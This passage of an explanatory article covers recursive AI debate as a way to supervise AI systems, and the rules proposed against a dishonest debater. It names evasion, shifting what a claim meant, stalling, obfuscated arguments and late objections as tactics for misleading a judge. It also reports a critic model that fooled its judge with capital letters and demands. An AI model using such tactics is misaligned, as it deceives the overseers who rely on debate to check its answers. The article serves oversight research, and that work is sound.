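# Splitting, stalling and refusing to commit: how a dishonest debater can exploit recursive AI debate, and the rules proposed against it

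## How recursive debate works and where it can be obstructed

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot check. Two AI systems argue over the answer to a question, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018), and researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind have since developed several versions. In a recursive debate, each round focuses on one disputed part of the previous round's argument, until the dispute is small enough for the judge to settle.

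Recursive debate addresses a problem in training AI systems. Developers train these systems by rewarding good outputs, so somebody has to judge which outputs are good. That is easy enough when a person can do the task, and manageable when a person can only recognise success, as with a simulated robot doing a backflip. But people can't reliably judge a proof thousands of pages long, or research with a flaw too subtle for them to notice. *Writeup*, an account by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues of experiments with human debaters at OpenAI in 2019, compares the situation to paying a physicist according to how good the answers look to a layperson, which would likely lead to lazy and wrong physics.

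Debate adds a second system, as able as the first, which gains by exposing the first one's mistakes. Irving and colleagues use the board game Go to explain why this might help. When AlphaZero, a program that plays far better than any human, proposes a move, a novice cannot tell whether it is good. But another copy of AlphaZero can play the best countermove it finds, the first copy can reply, and at the end of the game the novice can count the score. Debate assumes that in such a contest "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues call this an empirical question, but a clever liar can influence the answer by keeping refutations from reaching the judge.

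### From nine primes to one small claim

A round of recursive debate begins with a claim. The debater who made it offers a decomposition, which is a set of smaller claims, called subclaims, and the assertion that together they establish the original claim. The opponent picks a subclaim it believes to be false. That subclaim becomes the claim for the next round, and its author has to break it down. This repeats until the debaters reach a leaf, a claim that is not broken down further and that the judge decides. Whoever wins the leaf wins the debate. Protocols differ in who splits the claims and who chooses which subclaim to debate next, but they share this structure.

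Barnes and colleagues illustrate it with the claim that there are 9 primes up to 20. There are 8: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19. With the subclaims filled in, the debate might run as follows.

1. The dishonest debater, who defends the figure of 9, splits the range in half: 5 primes up to 10, and 4 from 11 to 20. The second subclaim is true. The honest debater, who defends the correct answer, disputes the first.
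2. The dishonest debater now has to justify 5 primes up to 10, and offers 3 primes up to 5, plus 2 that are greater than 5 and at most 10. The 3 are genuine (2, 3 and 5), so the honest debater disputes the 2.
3. The judge looks at 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10, finds that only 7 is prime, and rules for the honest debater.

The judge could find the error by adding small numbers and inspecting five of them, without counting all the primes up to 20. The dishonest debater claimed 9 primes when there are 8, so at least one of the counts that added up to 9 had to be too high. The same logic applies to arguments that don't involve counting. If a set of subclaims implies a claim and the claim is false, at least one of the subclaims must also be false. When this holds in every round, a chain of false subclaims leads from the original false claim down to a leaf.

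Irving and colleagues use a larger version of the same example, in which the halving continues until one number is left for the judge to test. A dispute about the primes up to a million would take about twenty rounds.

The saving grows quickly with the size of the argument. The width of a decomposition, q, is its number of subclaims, and the depth limit, d, is the maximum number of rounds. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) notes that someone checking the whole argument would face q<sup>d</sup> leaves. With ten subclaims per claim and five rounds, that makes 100,000 leaves, of which the judge reads one. Irving and colleagues proved that if the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, a judge capable only of quick checks can obtain correct answers to every problem in a class called PSPACE, which includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the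 number of turns. Much of the later trouble comes from dropping the assumption of unlimited computing power.

If the leaf turns out to be true, the judge accepts the entire argument after reading almost none of it, on the grounds that a capable opponent looked for the weakest spot and chose this one. Elizabeth Barnes, who ran the OpenAI experiments, told the podcaster Daniel Filan that a transcript is evidence for the winning answer only if the losing side actually raised the relevant criticisms. An error that the honest debater cannot bring before the judge therefore has no effect on the verdict.

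### What the honest debater needs

The prime debate went smoothly because the honest debater had several things in its favour that a real argument may not provide.

First, the claims in the example were definite. Suppose the dishonest debater had instead said "2 primes between 5 and 10". If the range includes 5, the statement is true, since 5 and 7 are both prime, but the debater has counted 5 twice. If the range excludes 5, the addition works but the statement is false. The argument fails under either reading, so the dishonest debater can escape only by using one reading when the opponent attacks the count and the other when it attacks the addition. Besides using definite wording, a debater must therefore stay bound by what it said, whichever part of the argument is disputed later.

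A small experiment in the 2018 proposal shows how much commitment can help the honest debater. Two programs saw an image of a handwritten digit and took turns revealing single pixels to a judge, an image classifier that saw nothing else. One program argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. Shown six random pixels, the classifier named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When the debaters chose the six pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of games if the liar had to name its false digit at the start, and 74.4% if the liar did not have to commit and won whenever the classifier named any wrong digit. With four pixels the gap was wider, at 85.2% against 59.7%. Commitment probably also helps the honest debater in arguments in English, but these numbers will not carry over, because sentences are very different from pixels and the debaters could not fake the pixels they revealed.

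The honest debater also needs subclaims that are relevant to the claim and together imply it. "The only even prime is 2" and "no prime above 5 ends in a 5" are both true, but neither helps show that the count is 9. An opponent who can only object by picking a false subclaim would have no way to challenge them. Formal protocols deal with this by having everyone agree in advance on how the parts combine. In the protocol that Li and colleagues describe, all parties accept a simple procedure that computes the answer to the whole from the answers to the parts, and a debater who offers parts that the procedure rejects loses immediately. For counting, the procedure is addition. Arguments about physics or the quality of a research paper rarely have such a procedure, and without one somebody has to judge whether the parts support the whole.

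The debate also has to make progress, so each subclaim should be easier to settle than the claim it supports. The argument "There are 9 primes up to 20 because there are 9 primes below 21" is definite, relevant and valid, but it doesn't help the judge because the subclaim is as hard to settle as the original claim.

A decomposition of a claim is well-formed if its subclaims are definite, are relevant to the claim, together imply it, and are each easier to settle than the claim itself.

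Even if every decomposition is well formed, the honest side can still lose if the debate has too few rounds to reach the error or if the honest debater can't find it. A dishonest debater who splits off one number at a time (the primes up to 19, and then whether 20 is prime) can take up to 19 rounds to isolate a single number, while halving the range takes at most 5. Under a depth limit of 5, this can block the honest side as effectively as not splitting at all. Finding the error is trivial for primes up to 20. For primes up to a number hundreds of digits long, the honest debater may be quite sure that the total is wrong without knowing which half of the range holds the surplus. An argument is called obfuscated when both sides can know it is wrong but neither can find the wrong step.

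A dishonest debater can attack each of these needs. *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, lists the problems that came up in the OpenAI experiments and the rule adopted against each. The one problem they could not fix was obfuscated arguments. The table below starts from their list and adds the late objection, a danger in any debate where one side speaks last, and a more recent response to obfuscated arguments.

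| Tactic | Need it attacks | Rule proposed against it | Where the case appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague answers and dodged questions | Definite claims | Structured rounds with written claims and objections, one of which becomes the next topic | Dodging questions in human physics debates |
| Shifted meanings | Commitment to earlier claims | Cross-examination: questions to a saved copy of the opponent that does not know how the debate went on | Changing what a claim meant between rounds |
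| Repetition and slow splitting | Parts that get easier; enough rounds | Recursion payment: a debater gives up a little of its score to choose where to zoom | Repeating questions and using up the rounds; Delay attacks in blockchain computation disputes |
| Parts too hard to search | An error the honest debater can find | Stability: accept only arguments in which small errors in the subclaims' probabilities barely move the verdict | Splitting a false claim into parts nobody can check; Making the splitter show where the opponent is wrong |
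| Irrelevant parts | Subclaims that imply the claim | A separate question in each round about whether the parts support the answer | Offering parts that do not support the claim |
| Late objections | Enough rounds to reply | Simultaneous moves, so that nobody speaks last | Holding back the real objection until the last turn |

Having the judge punish vagueness or length wherever they appear does not work, because honest debaters produce both. Barnes and colleagues point out that anyone explaining an unfamiliar concept in a couple of hundred characters will say something ambiguous, and Barnes and Christiano found that honest arguments about physics problems could also run long and depend on many steps. A useful rule has to make the tactic hurt a dishonest debater's chances of winning without hurting an honest debater who makes the same moves, which is much harder to design than a blanket penalty.

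### What a stalling debater can use up

Stalling works by exhausting something, and debates run short of three different things.

Rounds are the most visible target for obstruction. Repetition and slow splitting use up the depth limit directly, and an objection held back until the last turn gets much of its force from there being no round left to answer it.

Judges can read and follow only a limited amount of argument. In the 2019 experiments, they had at most ten minutes per debate, and the rules limited each argument to 250 characters. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate of 100 statements before a person who can follow only three at a time. Evasion and shifted meanings use up some of this limited capacity, because the honest debater has to use some of its words to explain what the other debater is doing, and the explanation is often harder to follow than the evasion.

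The opponent's computation is a separate limit from the length of the transcript and the judge's attention. If the parts of a claim are too hard to search, the honest debater runs out of computation even when the transcript is short and the judge is attentive. Li and colleagues mention an earlier protocol that asks the judge only one question but does not reduce the machines' work, since its total running time still grows like q<sup>d</sup>. Raising the depth limit does not help a debater in this position either, because each extra round multiplies the number of leaves to search by q.

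A dishonest debater can benefit from any of this without winning outright. Barnes told Filan that forced draws worried the team as much as dishonest wins, because a method that keeps ending in draws is unusable.

### Why a winning tactic becomes a learned tactic

Irving and colleagues designed debate as a training method. Two systems debate, the judge's verdicts serve as the reward, and after training the developer can use the opening answers without running the debate. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, report on a Google DeepMind project that works this way. One model proposes a solution to a competition mathematics problem, another criticises it, and a judge model decides whether the solution is correct. At deployment, the team keeps only the proposer's first response.

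A dishonest tactic can do more harm in training than in a single debate, because every win makes the winning behaviour more likely next time. Nobody has to intend the tactic or even notice it. The DeepMind critic pointed out real mistakes, but it also used bold type, capital letters and demands that the judge recognise a "catastrophic" flaw. In preliminary runs with no limit on the length of its visible output, it fooled the judge and the proposer's accuracy collapsed. With the limit in place, debate training closed about 45% of the gap in peak accuracy between a single model trained on the judge's verdicts and one trained on the true answers. Brown-Cohen and Kenton are fairly relaxed about a critic that lies, provided the opening answers improve. That seems right but incomplete, because a critic that can beat correct solutions as easily as wrong ones gives the proposer little incentive to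 be correct.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied reward quality without training on the reward. On programming and logic tasks, adding a critic helped a weaker judge label answers in three of five model pairings. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. Cutting the later rebuttals made no measurable difference.

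These results are encouraging for debate as a source of reward, but they provide little evidence about zooming. In both projects the models exchanged a proposal, a critique and at most a few replies, so a debater had no long chain of subclaims in which to stall. The most detailed observations of people stalling skilfully still come from the physics debates at OpenAI.

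## Dodging questions in human physics debates

In the OpenAI experiments, which ran through the second half of 2019, people played the AI systems. Two debaters who understood a physics problem argued about it in front of a judge who did not, and the dishonest debater could use any trick that worked.

The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that take careful thought but little calculation. In one, a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts, and the reader has to work out what happens to the water level. The level stays the same, because a floating object displaces its own weight of water, the ice melts into that same weight of water, and the air in the bubble weighs almost nothing. A debater who knows this can still find it hard to defend the answer against an opponent who keeps bringing up the bubble.

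Barnes and colleagues looked for questions that smart, attentive judges often got wrong and debaters reliably got right. Several promising questions failed because the team, while preparing the dishonest side, found a reasonable case for a different answer. A complaint that a question is badly specified can therefore be true, which is partly why it works as an excuse for not answering.

### A target and very few measurements

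The team first planned a statistical comparison. Debaters took turns writing up to 350 characters of free text, and workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, were to judge the transcripts. The researchers would then compare the workers' accuracy with that of judges who had read nothing and judges who had read a single explanation of either the right or the wrong answer. They moved away from this design partly because such workers tend to rush. But the debates still did not work reliably with judges whom Barnes and colleagues describe as very smart and motivated, even though these judges could interact with the debaters and spent about an hour on the task.

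The researchers then set a goal they could check more quickly. Judges should pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time within the ten minutes allowed for each debate, and participants should come away feeling that dishonest answers were at a fundamental disadvantage. Barnes and Christiano explain that the team screened judges for later debates. Each judge had to get all five questions right on a critical reasoning test and at least one easy physics problem wrong.

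The 90% figure is a target, not a result. Barnes and colleagues do not report an accuracy rate for the free-text debates, the number of debates, or how often each kind of evasion occurred. They worked mostly with people inside the project, and in at least one debate Barnes played both sides. Barnes told Filan that "experiments" was "a slightly strong word" for what they were doing. Their account is good evidence that evasion can defeat able judges, but readers can learn almost nothing from it about how often that happens.

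The 90% target was also demanding. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), a study on other material, debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%, still far below that target.

### How the dishonest debater got away

Free-text debate has no rule about what a reply must address. When the honest debater asked a question or pointed to a weak step, the dishonest debater would change the subject, and the judge had trouble keeping track of which objections had been answered. At other times the dishonest debater claimed not to understand the question, or said it was too imprecise to answer. Often each side ended up restating the most compelling part of its case in slightly different words.

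One exchange about icebergs combines several of these moves. The honest debater had just secured agreement on a point, and then asked whether the water level would still stay the same after melting if the ice had uneven density, however the density varied. The question was well chosen because answering yes means accepting that the distribution of mass inside the ice makes no difference, and an air bubble is little more than a region of very low density. Anyone who answers no has to explain how floating ice could melt into more or less water than it displaces.

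The dishonest debater said neither, and instead asked what "the density varying" meant and whether the overall density was supposed to stay constant. The dishonest debater then raised a new question, asking why the honest debater gave the same answer for two icebergs with different densities.

Barnes and colleagues describe this as playing for time and trying to take control of the debate. The reply looks respectable to an outsider, since an honest physicist might also ask about the overall density. The request was unnecessary because the question already covered every kind of variation, and because the level stays the same in either case, but a lay judge doesn't know this. The honest debater has to explain the first question, deal with the new one, and remind the judge that the first is still open.

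Filan asked whether this was just a limit of human comprehension, which a smart enough judge would overcome. Barnes thought the problem was more fundamental. If two physicists each say the other has made a mistake, a listener who doesn't know the subject can read every word closely and still not know which alleged mistake to pursue. The debaters do know, so better rules would have to use their knowledge.

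Studies of political debate have found that listeners often miss dodges. In *The Artful Dodger* (2011), Rogers and Norton showed 333 people a mock debate in which one speaker gave the same answer about universal health care whatever the question. Later, 85% of viewers could pick the question out from four options when it had been about health care, but only 45% could when it had been about illegal drugs. Many of the rest thought the speaker had been asked about health care. Without special instructions, 39% of viewers remembered the drugs question, compared with 69% of those told in advance to check whether the speakers answered what they were asked. In a later experiment, leaving the question on the screen during the answer raised the share who remembered it from 39% to 88%.

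Rogers and Norton also found that people liked a speaker who fluently answered the wrong question better than one who stumbled through an answer to the right one (3.24 versus 2.78 on a six-point scale). These studies tested memory and likeability, not whether listeners reached the correct conclusion, and the opponent never pointed out the dodge. They still give some reason to keep the disputed point in writing in front of the judge, and they suggest that an honest debater who stumbles while explaining that the opponent dodged may make a worse impression than the opponent.

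### When a reply lands too far away

Listeners notice some dodges. When Rogers and Norton replaced a question about drugs with one about the War on Terror, 70% of listeners remembered the new question, and they rated the speaker lower.

The game theorists Glazer and Rubinstein report related evidence in *A Game Theoretic Approach to the Pragmatics of Debate*. They asked students at Tel Aviv University to imagine disagreeing with a friend about whether a band is good. The friend praises the musician on the far left, and there is time for one reply, either that the second musician from the left was terrible or that the fourth was. About 66% found the first reply more persuasive, although both replies report one bad musician. Glazer and Rubinstein suggest that listeners hear the reply about the fourth musician as an admission that the ones in between were not bad, since the speaker would otherwise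 have mentioned one of them.

Glazer and Rubinstein's earlier surveys showed the same pattern. In *Debates and Decisions* (2001), 58 students had to answer evidence about Tuesday's television programmes with evidence about either Wednesday's or Thursday's. Although the days counted equally, 69% chose Wednesday.

A small model shows how this preference could be sensible, though it may look like a fallacy. Suppose that five facts are each equally likely to favour either side, and the listener wants to side with the majority of them. The debaters know all five, cannot lie, and may reveal only one each. If the listener just counts the revealed facts, the debaters tie. The listener does better by deciding in advance which replies defeat which arguments. Under one of the best rules, only fact 2 defeats fact 1. A second debater who answers fact 1 with fact 3 loses, because the listener infers that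 fact 2 doesn't favour that debater. This rule gives the wrong verdict in just 3 of the 32 possible cases.

An off-target reply can count against the debater who makes it, which helps the honest side a little, but only if judges recognise that the reply is off target. Anyone can see how far apart two musicians are standing, but a lay judge can't easily tell whether a reply about overall density is relevant to a point about uneven density or a distraction from it. A skilful dodger will stay on topic while avoiding the question. The penalty can also fall on an honest debater whose best reply comes from a different part of the problem.

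Debate organisers could instead appoint someone to look out for evasion. Barnes suggested to Filan that monitors might watch for anything suspicious, or that the debaters could debate whether a claim used a dubious persuasive strategy. But evasions are hard to label. *ttda704 at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) describes a 2026 competition in which language software sorted answers from White House interviews using nine labels, including dodging, deflection, claiming ignorance and clarification. *SG-UniBuc-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) reports that agreement between the human annotators on these labels was 0.48, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In *CLaC at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026), a combination of language models scored 59 out of 100 on the same task. Those interviews were about politics, and judges of a physics debate would also need to know some physics.

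### The structured round

The OpenAI team chose to change what debaters could do. In the rules that Barnes and colleagues settled on, a round runs as follows.

1. Both debaters write an argument simultaneously. Each gives two to four claims in support of a position, and the position and claims together can take up at most 250 characters.
2. Both write objections simultaneously, again within 250 characters. They can make as many as will fit, against single claims or against the structure of the argument.
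3. Each debater concedes or challenges the objections to their own argument. A conceded objection becomes part of that argument.
4. One challenged objection becomes the topic of the next round. One debater defends the original claim, the other defends the objection, and the depth limit falls by one.
5. When the depth limit reaches zero, or when no challenged objection remains, the judge decides the last dispute. Whoever wins it wins the whole debate.

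Under these rules, the honest debater in the iceberg exchange would have written an objection, perhaps that uneven density doesn't change the level. The dishonest debater would then have had to concede or challenge it, even if they claimed not to understand it. A debater who thinks an objection is badly specified can challenge it on that ground, but the objection may then become the topic of the next round. To handle complaints about the wording of the physics problem itself, Barnes and Christiano later added a "question-definer", a person with no more physics knowledge than a judge, who clarified the question without seeing the debate.

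The dishonest debater would have to turn the new question about the two icebergs into an objection to one of the honest debater's claims. This could be added to the honest debater's objection but could not replace it. Repetition also becomes less useful, because the judge decides the last and narrowest dispute. But the judge can still read the earlier rounds for context, so a catchy argument from the first round may have some influence.

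Simultaneous writing also addresses an imbalance that Barnes and colleagues had noticed. A dishonest debater could set the framework for a problem and leave the honest one only attacking it, which went worse for the honest side than making its own case. Under the new rules, both debaters present an argument and both attack one. But writing simultaneously may give the judge less information. In Glazer and Rubinstein's model, the best rule for simultaneous arguments makes 5 expected errors across the 32 cases, compared with 3 when one debater answers the other, because a listener learns from what a debater chooses as a reply. The structured round recovers some of that information by having objections come after arguments. The model also assumes that nobody can lie, so it is only a loose guide.

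Barnes and Christiano list the structured format as their solution to evasiveness. They add that in free text a dishonest debater could still turn attention away from weak points or deliberately misread the opponent. They don't report a test of the same questions with and without the structure. However, the team's remaining complaints about structured debates were mostly about other tactics, which suggests that plain dodging was no longer the easiest way to win.

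### What a concession tells the judge

Debaters have to be able to concede points, because honest debaters make small mistakes and opponents raise true but minor objections. If debaters had to contest every objection, an honest one could lose the whole debate over a detail. But a debater can also concede a point to avoid arguing about it, so the judge has to decide how to interpret the concession.

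When a debate ended early because nobody challenged an objection, Barnes and colleagues told judges to assume that they would more likely than not have accepted any conceded objection after a full debate. Judges were also told to assume that no other claim had an obvious objection they would probably have accepted. The researchers were "pretty sure" that this was wrong.

They reason roughly that a dishonest debater with a 10% chance of winning should make any objection with a better chance of success, including many bad ones. Suppose one of these has a 15% chance. The honest debater would win 85% of the time by challenging it, so if conceding the point would leave an 88% chance of winning, the honest debater should concede. The judge would then treat the objection as probably valid, although a full debate would have led the judge to reject it 85% of the time.

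A debater's failure to raise an objection is just as hard for the judge to interpret. The objection may have been false, too risky, or too long for the space. The right inference depends on how debaters choose which objections to raise and concede, and they choose partly by predicting what the judge will infer. Barnes and colleagues left this problem unresolved.

Read literally, the rules also let a dishonest debater win after conceding a fatal objection. If the honest debater raises one fatal objection and one weak one, the dishonest debater can concede the fatal one and challenge the weak one. The weak objection then becomes the topic, and whoever wins that round wins the debate. The judge may notice the earlier concession but has instructions to decide the last dispute. An honest debater can avoid this by raising only the fatal objection, if they know which one it is.

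Judges are also instructed to assume that at least one debater is perfectly honest. This makes evasion riskier, because convincing evidence that a debater has misled the judge is enough to decide against that debater. The assumption makes sense when one side really is honest, but early in training both AI systems may be evasive. Barnes and colleagues worried that a judge who rewards only complete honesty would then give the systems no reason to become slightly more honest.

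### Draws

Barnes and colleagues list delay and deliberate confusion as possible ways to force a draw, but they don't describe a debater who used either under the structured rules. If these strategies were a real danger, they expected to find them by experiment and then remove them.

If the judge tosses a coin in drawn debates and decides all the others correctly, accuracy falls below the 90% target once more than a fifth of debates end in a draw. A debater with a bad answer benefits greatly from a draw, because the coin toss gives them an even chance of winning a debate they would otherwise lose.

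To make the test harder, Barnes and colleagues let the dishonest debater choose which challenged objection to pursue. That debater could object to an obscure detail of the honest argument, wait for the challenge, and then steer the debate to a question the judge can't settle. Barnes told Filan that this danger was the reason for the recursion payment. Keeping the number of rounds finite doesn't remove the danger, because the debate may still end without helping the judge decide.

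### Fewer claims and vaguer ones

The limits on claims and characters stopped a dishonest debater from overwhelming the judge with text. In each round, the two arguments and two sets of objections came to at most 1,000 characters, less than a page. Each argument could make no more than four claims, so a debater couldn't hide one false claim among forty. Debaters could also number a piece of text and refer back to it, which saved space.

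But 250 characters is very little. A debater who uses all four claims must fit in five statements, including the position they support, at an average of 50 characters each. In the free-text debate, the honest debater's question about uneven density took about 190 characters, and it was fairly efficient. A shorter version would probably omit the phrase that covered every kind of variation, which is what made the opponent's request for clarification unnecessary.

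Barnes and colleagues found that such vagueness often let a dishonest debater reinterpret a claim even after committing to it. Raising the length limit would let debaters be more precise, but it would also give judges more to read and dishonest debaters more places to hide flaws in their arguments. The team kept the limit and added cross-examination, which takes up none of the judge's time.

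## Changing what a claim meant between rounds

In one of the OpenAI physics debates, an iceberg with a large air bubble inside it floats in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement (the volume of water it pushes aside) increases, so the water spills over. The conclusion is false, but it is hard to show a judge why. Barnes and colleagues explain that "the iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice together with the trapped air, and the dishonest debater could switch between the two.

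To illustrate the switch with invented numbers, suppose the iceberg weighs 90 kilograms and therefore displaces 90 litres of water. At first, 80 litres of ice and 10 litres of air lie below the waterline. When the air leaks out and water fills the hollow, the iceberg settles until 90 litres of ice lie below the waterline. The displacement of the ice alone has risen from 80 litres to 90, but the displacement of the ice and air together is still 90 litres, so the water level in the tub doesn't change.

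If the honest debater disputes that the displacement increased, the dishonest debater can claim that "the iceberg" meant only the ice, which makes the statement true. If the honest debater disputes that the water spills over, the dishonest debater can claim that it meant the ice and the air together, since a larger total displacement would raise the water. Each step can be defended separately, but no single meaning of "the iceberg" makes both correct.

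In general, the dishonest debater supports a conclusion Y by claiming X and claiming that X implies Y. X has one reading that is true but doesn't imply Y, and another that implies Y but is false. Barnes and colleagues compare this to the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which someone makes a bold claim and, when challenged, says they only meant a modest one. Recursive debate makes the fallacy harder to catch because each round deals with one step of the argument. A judge who looks mainly at the last round will see the defence of X or the defence of the inference from X to Y, but probably not both.

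### Why explaining the switch doesn't work

"The iceberg's displacement" has several more meanings than two, so the honest debater can't settle the ambiguity by asking which of two meanings the opponent had in mind. The phrase could refer to the volume of ice below the waterline, or to the volume of water that the weight of the ice displaces, which is larger when part of the space below the waterline is air. "Weight" can mean mass times gravity or the force with which the iceberg presses down, which is slightly different because the surrounding air buoys the iceberg up. Someone could also count the air that the iceberg displaces as well as the water. Any of these differences could decide whether a sentence about displacement is correct.

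Every clarification uses more words, and some of those words will need clarifying too. As long as at least two readings fit everything the judge can read, the dishonest debater can wait to see which step the opponent attacks and then choose a reading.

The honest debater can also try to explain the change in meaning to the judge. In an example from Barnes and colleagues, the debater points out that the opponent first used the claim to argue that the total amount of displaced water increases, and now defends only an increase for the ice. This explanation takes up about 220 of the 250 characters allowed for a whole argument, and the judge has to look back at an earlier round to check it. Barnes and colleagues report that explanations like this might work sometimes but didn't seem to work reliably, and displacement is a fairly simple concept compared with those that an advanced AI system might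 need to discuss.

A blanket rule against ambiguity would also penalize the honest debater. The core of the correct answer is "the iceberg displaces its own weight of water", and a dishonest debater could win by objecting that "iceberg" and "weight" are ambiguous. The rule has to target a debater who relies on two meanings at once.

### Questioning a saved copy

Cross-examination does this by asking the dishonest debater what a claim meant before that debater knows which meaning will be useful. This is possible because a developer can save a copy of an AI system at any point and run it later. Under the rules Barnes and colleagues wrote, it works as follows.

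1. A debater makes a claim, and the system keeps a copy of that debater as it was immediately after writing the claim.
2. The opponent chooses the claim, or an earlier objection or answer, and writes a question about it in at most 200 characters.
3. The saved copy answers in at most 200 characters. It knows nothing about what happened in the debate after it made the claim.
4. The opponent can ask the same question perhaps ten times and pick which answer to use.
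5. The opponent decides which step of the argument to attack, and can show the judge the question and answer in place of an argument of their own.

The judge doesn't have to read all the questioning, only the exchange that the opponent chooses to show. The copy also can't tailor its answer to the attack, because the opponent can choose what to attack after seeing the answer.

In the iceberg debate, the honest debater would ask whether "the iceberg's displacement" means the volume of ice and air below the waterline or only the volume of ice. This question has three possible outcomes.

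- **Only the ice.** The honest debater attacks the inference. More ice is under water than before, but the water spills over only if the total displacement increases, and the dishonest debater hasn't claimed that it does.
- **The ice and the air.** The honest debater attacks the claim that the whole iceberg sinks lower. The air doesn't sink, it escapes.
- **A refusal, or "neither".** The honest debater rewords the question to deal with any complaint about it. If the copy still won't answer, the honest debater shows the judge the exchange as evidence of evasion.

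The dishonest debater could also answer differently each time. But if each copy has an even chance of giving the answer the honest debater needs, ten copies will all fail to give it only about once in a thousand times. The honest debater can then show that answer next to whatever the dishonest debater says later.

Refusal is the hardest outcome to deal with because, as the free-text debates had shown, a lay judge can't easily tell an evasive complaint from a fair one. Barnes and colleagues therefore discourage refusal in another way. A debater who won't say whether a claim C is true shouldn't be able to use C later. Suppose a debater replies that C "is framed in the wrong way" and can't really be called true or false. If they then rely on C, the opponent can show the judge that reply. In the iceberg case, a debater who refuses to say whether the total displacement increases can't conclude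 that the water spills over.

This seems like a good rule, because an honest debater loses little by following it. Some questions are badly framed, and an honest debater who says so gives up only the badly framed claim and can put forward a clearer one. The rule's weak point is that the judge has to recognise C when a debater brings it back in different words.

Barnes and colleagues write that cross-examination seemed to help in practice and looked promising in several examples, but they give no accuracy figures. They thought some dishonest strategy might still defeat it, probably by combining evasion with inconsistency.

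### A computation too big to describe

The theoretical case for cross-examination is Barnes and colleagues' claim that it extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows only polynomially (like a fixed power of the problem's size), however long the computation takes. NEXP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time, even if the solution itself is exponentially long. Ordinary debate can't go beyond PSPACE, because a computer could work out who wins by trying every possible continuation, one after another, with little more memory than it takes to hold one transcript.

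Their example is a machine that runs for 2<sup>n</sup> steps, which is more than a million trillion trillion steps when n is 100. The dishonest debater makes a false claim about the machine's final state, meaning the full contents of its memory at the end. If a state were short enough to write down, the debaters could use halving, as they did with the primes. The dishonest debater would give the state at the midpoint, the honest debater would challenge whichever half contained an error, and after n rounds they would reach a single step for the judge to check.

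Now suppose that one state is longer than the entire transcript. The dishonest debater can give only a short description of the midpoint, and many different states would fit that description. The honest debater can still handle this in the first round. Barnes and colleagues assume that exactly one midpoint follows from the true starting state and exactly one leads to the false final state. These two midpoints must differ in at least one bit, so the honest debater asks for that bit and then knows which half to challenge.

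After a couple of rounds, the states at the beginning, middle and end of the disputed stretch are all ambiguous. Exponentially many versions of the middle state may fit the beginning, and exponentially many others may fit the end, although none fits both. This is the same trick as with X1 and X2, but there are far too many readings to rule out one by one.

With cross-examination, the honest debater can question a copy of the opponent saved at the start of the game. Suppose the dishonest debater has a complete false history of the computation in mind. The honest debater can treat that history as if it were written down and trace the error to a single step. If the dishonest debater then changes one bit to make that last step look correct, the honest debater asks the original copy for that bit several times and shows the judge the contradiction.

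Two posts from 2020 compare methods for supervising AI by the class of problems they can handle. *Weak HCH accesses EXP* lists debate at PSPACE and debate with cross-examination at NEXP. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* points out that debate reaches a smaller class if one doesn't assume optimal play. Optimal play is a strong assumption here, because the debaters have to know an exponentially long history, and the honest debater has to know how the dishonest one would answer any question about it.

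Barnes and colleagues justified the last assumption by saying that the debaters are copies of each other and so know the same things. One reader objected that two copies given different puzzles would each work on their own puzzle and learn little about the other's. The reply, given with a fair amount of uncertainty, was that the debaters could share their internal processing as well as their weights (the numbers a model learns in training), which would make them more like one model consulted twice. By the end of 2020, Barnes and Christiano had concluded that debaters with realistic limits on their computation would fall far short of NEXP.

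### Versions for people

Nobody can save a copy of a human debater, so the OpenAI team needed rules that would give people roughly the same incentives.

One version uses backtracking. If a debater gets an answer they didn't expect, the debate goes back to the round in which the opponent made the claim. The opponent confirms what the claim means, and the debate continues from there, with the questioner free to make different choices. Once a debate runs to the end without backtracking, each debater must have been able to predict the other's answers, which is about as good as having those answers written down from the start.

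A debater who expects to lose can declare surprise again and again so that the debate never finishes. Barnes and colleagues accepted that the debaters would have to act in good faith. Barnes and Christiano later asked debaters to tell each other in advance as much as possible about how they would answer, which leads to fewer real surprises but doesn't stop a debater from claiming false ones.

The other version uses teams of two. Two players debate while their partners wait outside the room. The debaters can write notes, hidden from the judge, about what their claims mean. If one team suspects that an opponent has changed the meaning of a claim, it can issue a challenge. The opponent's partner then comes in, sees the debate only up to the original claim, and answers the same question the opponent answered. The challenger's partner reads the whole debate and both answers, then guesses which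 answer came from the opponent's partner. If the guess is correct, the challenger's team wins the debate. If the opponent changed the answer to suit the later argument, the two answers should differ, and the challenger's partner should guess correctly more often than chance.

Barnes and colleagues hadn't tested this method, and readers quickly found ways to exploit it. A blind guess is right half the time, so any team whose chance of winning falls below 50% should issue a challenge even if it suspects nothing. A challenge also lets the challenger's partner read the whole debate, while the opponent's partner sees only part of it, so a struggling team could issue one just to get a better-informed partner. If the rules allow only one challenge per debate, the dishonest team can use it up early.

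Barnes and Christiano later described a simpler version without the guessing. The partner sees the debate up to the original claim and answers the questions, so the debaters have a good reason to leave clear notes. This removes the reward for a lucky guess but leaves the honest team at risk if the partner misunderstands the notes.

### When honest answers disagree

One of the readers proposed replacing the guess with a yes-or-no question that the debater and the partner would both answer. The challenger would win if their answers differed. The challenger would then gain nothing by bluffing against a team that gives consistent answers.

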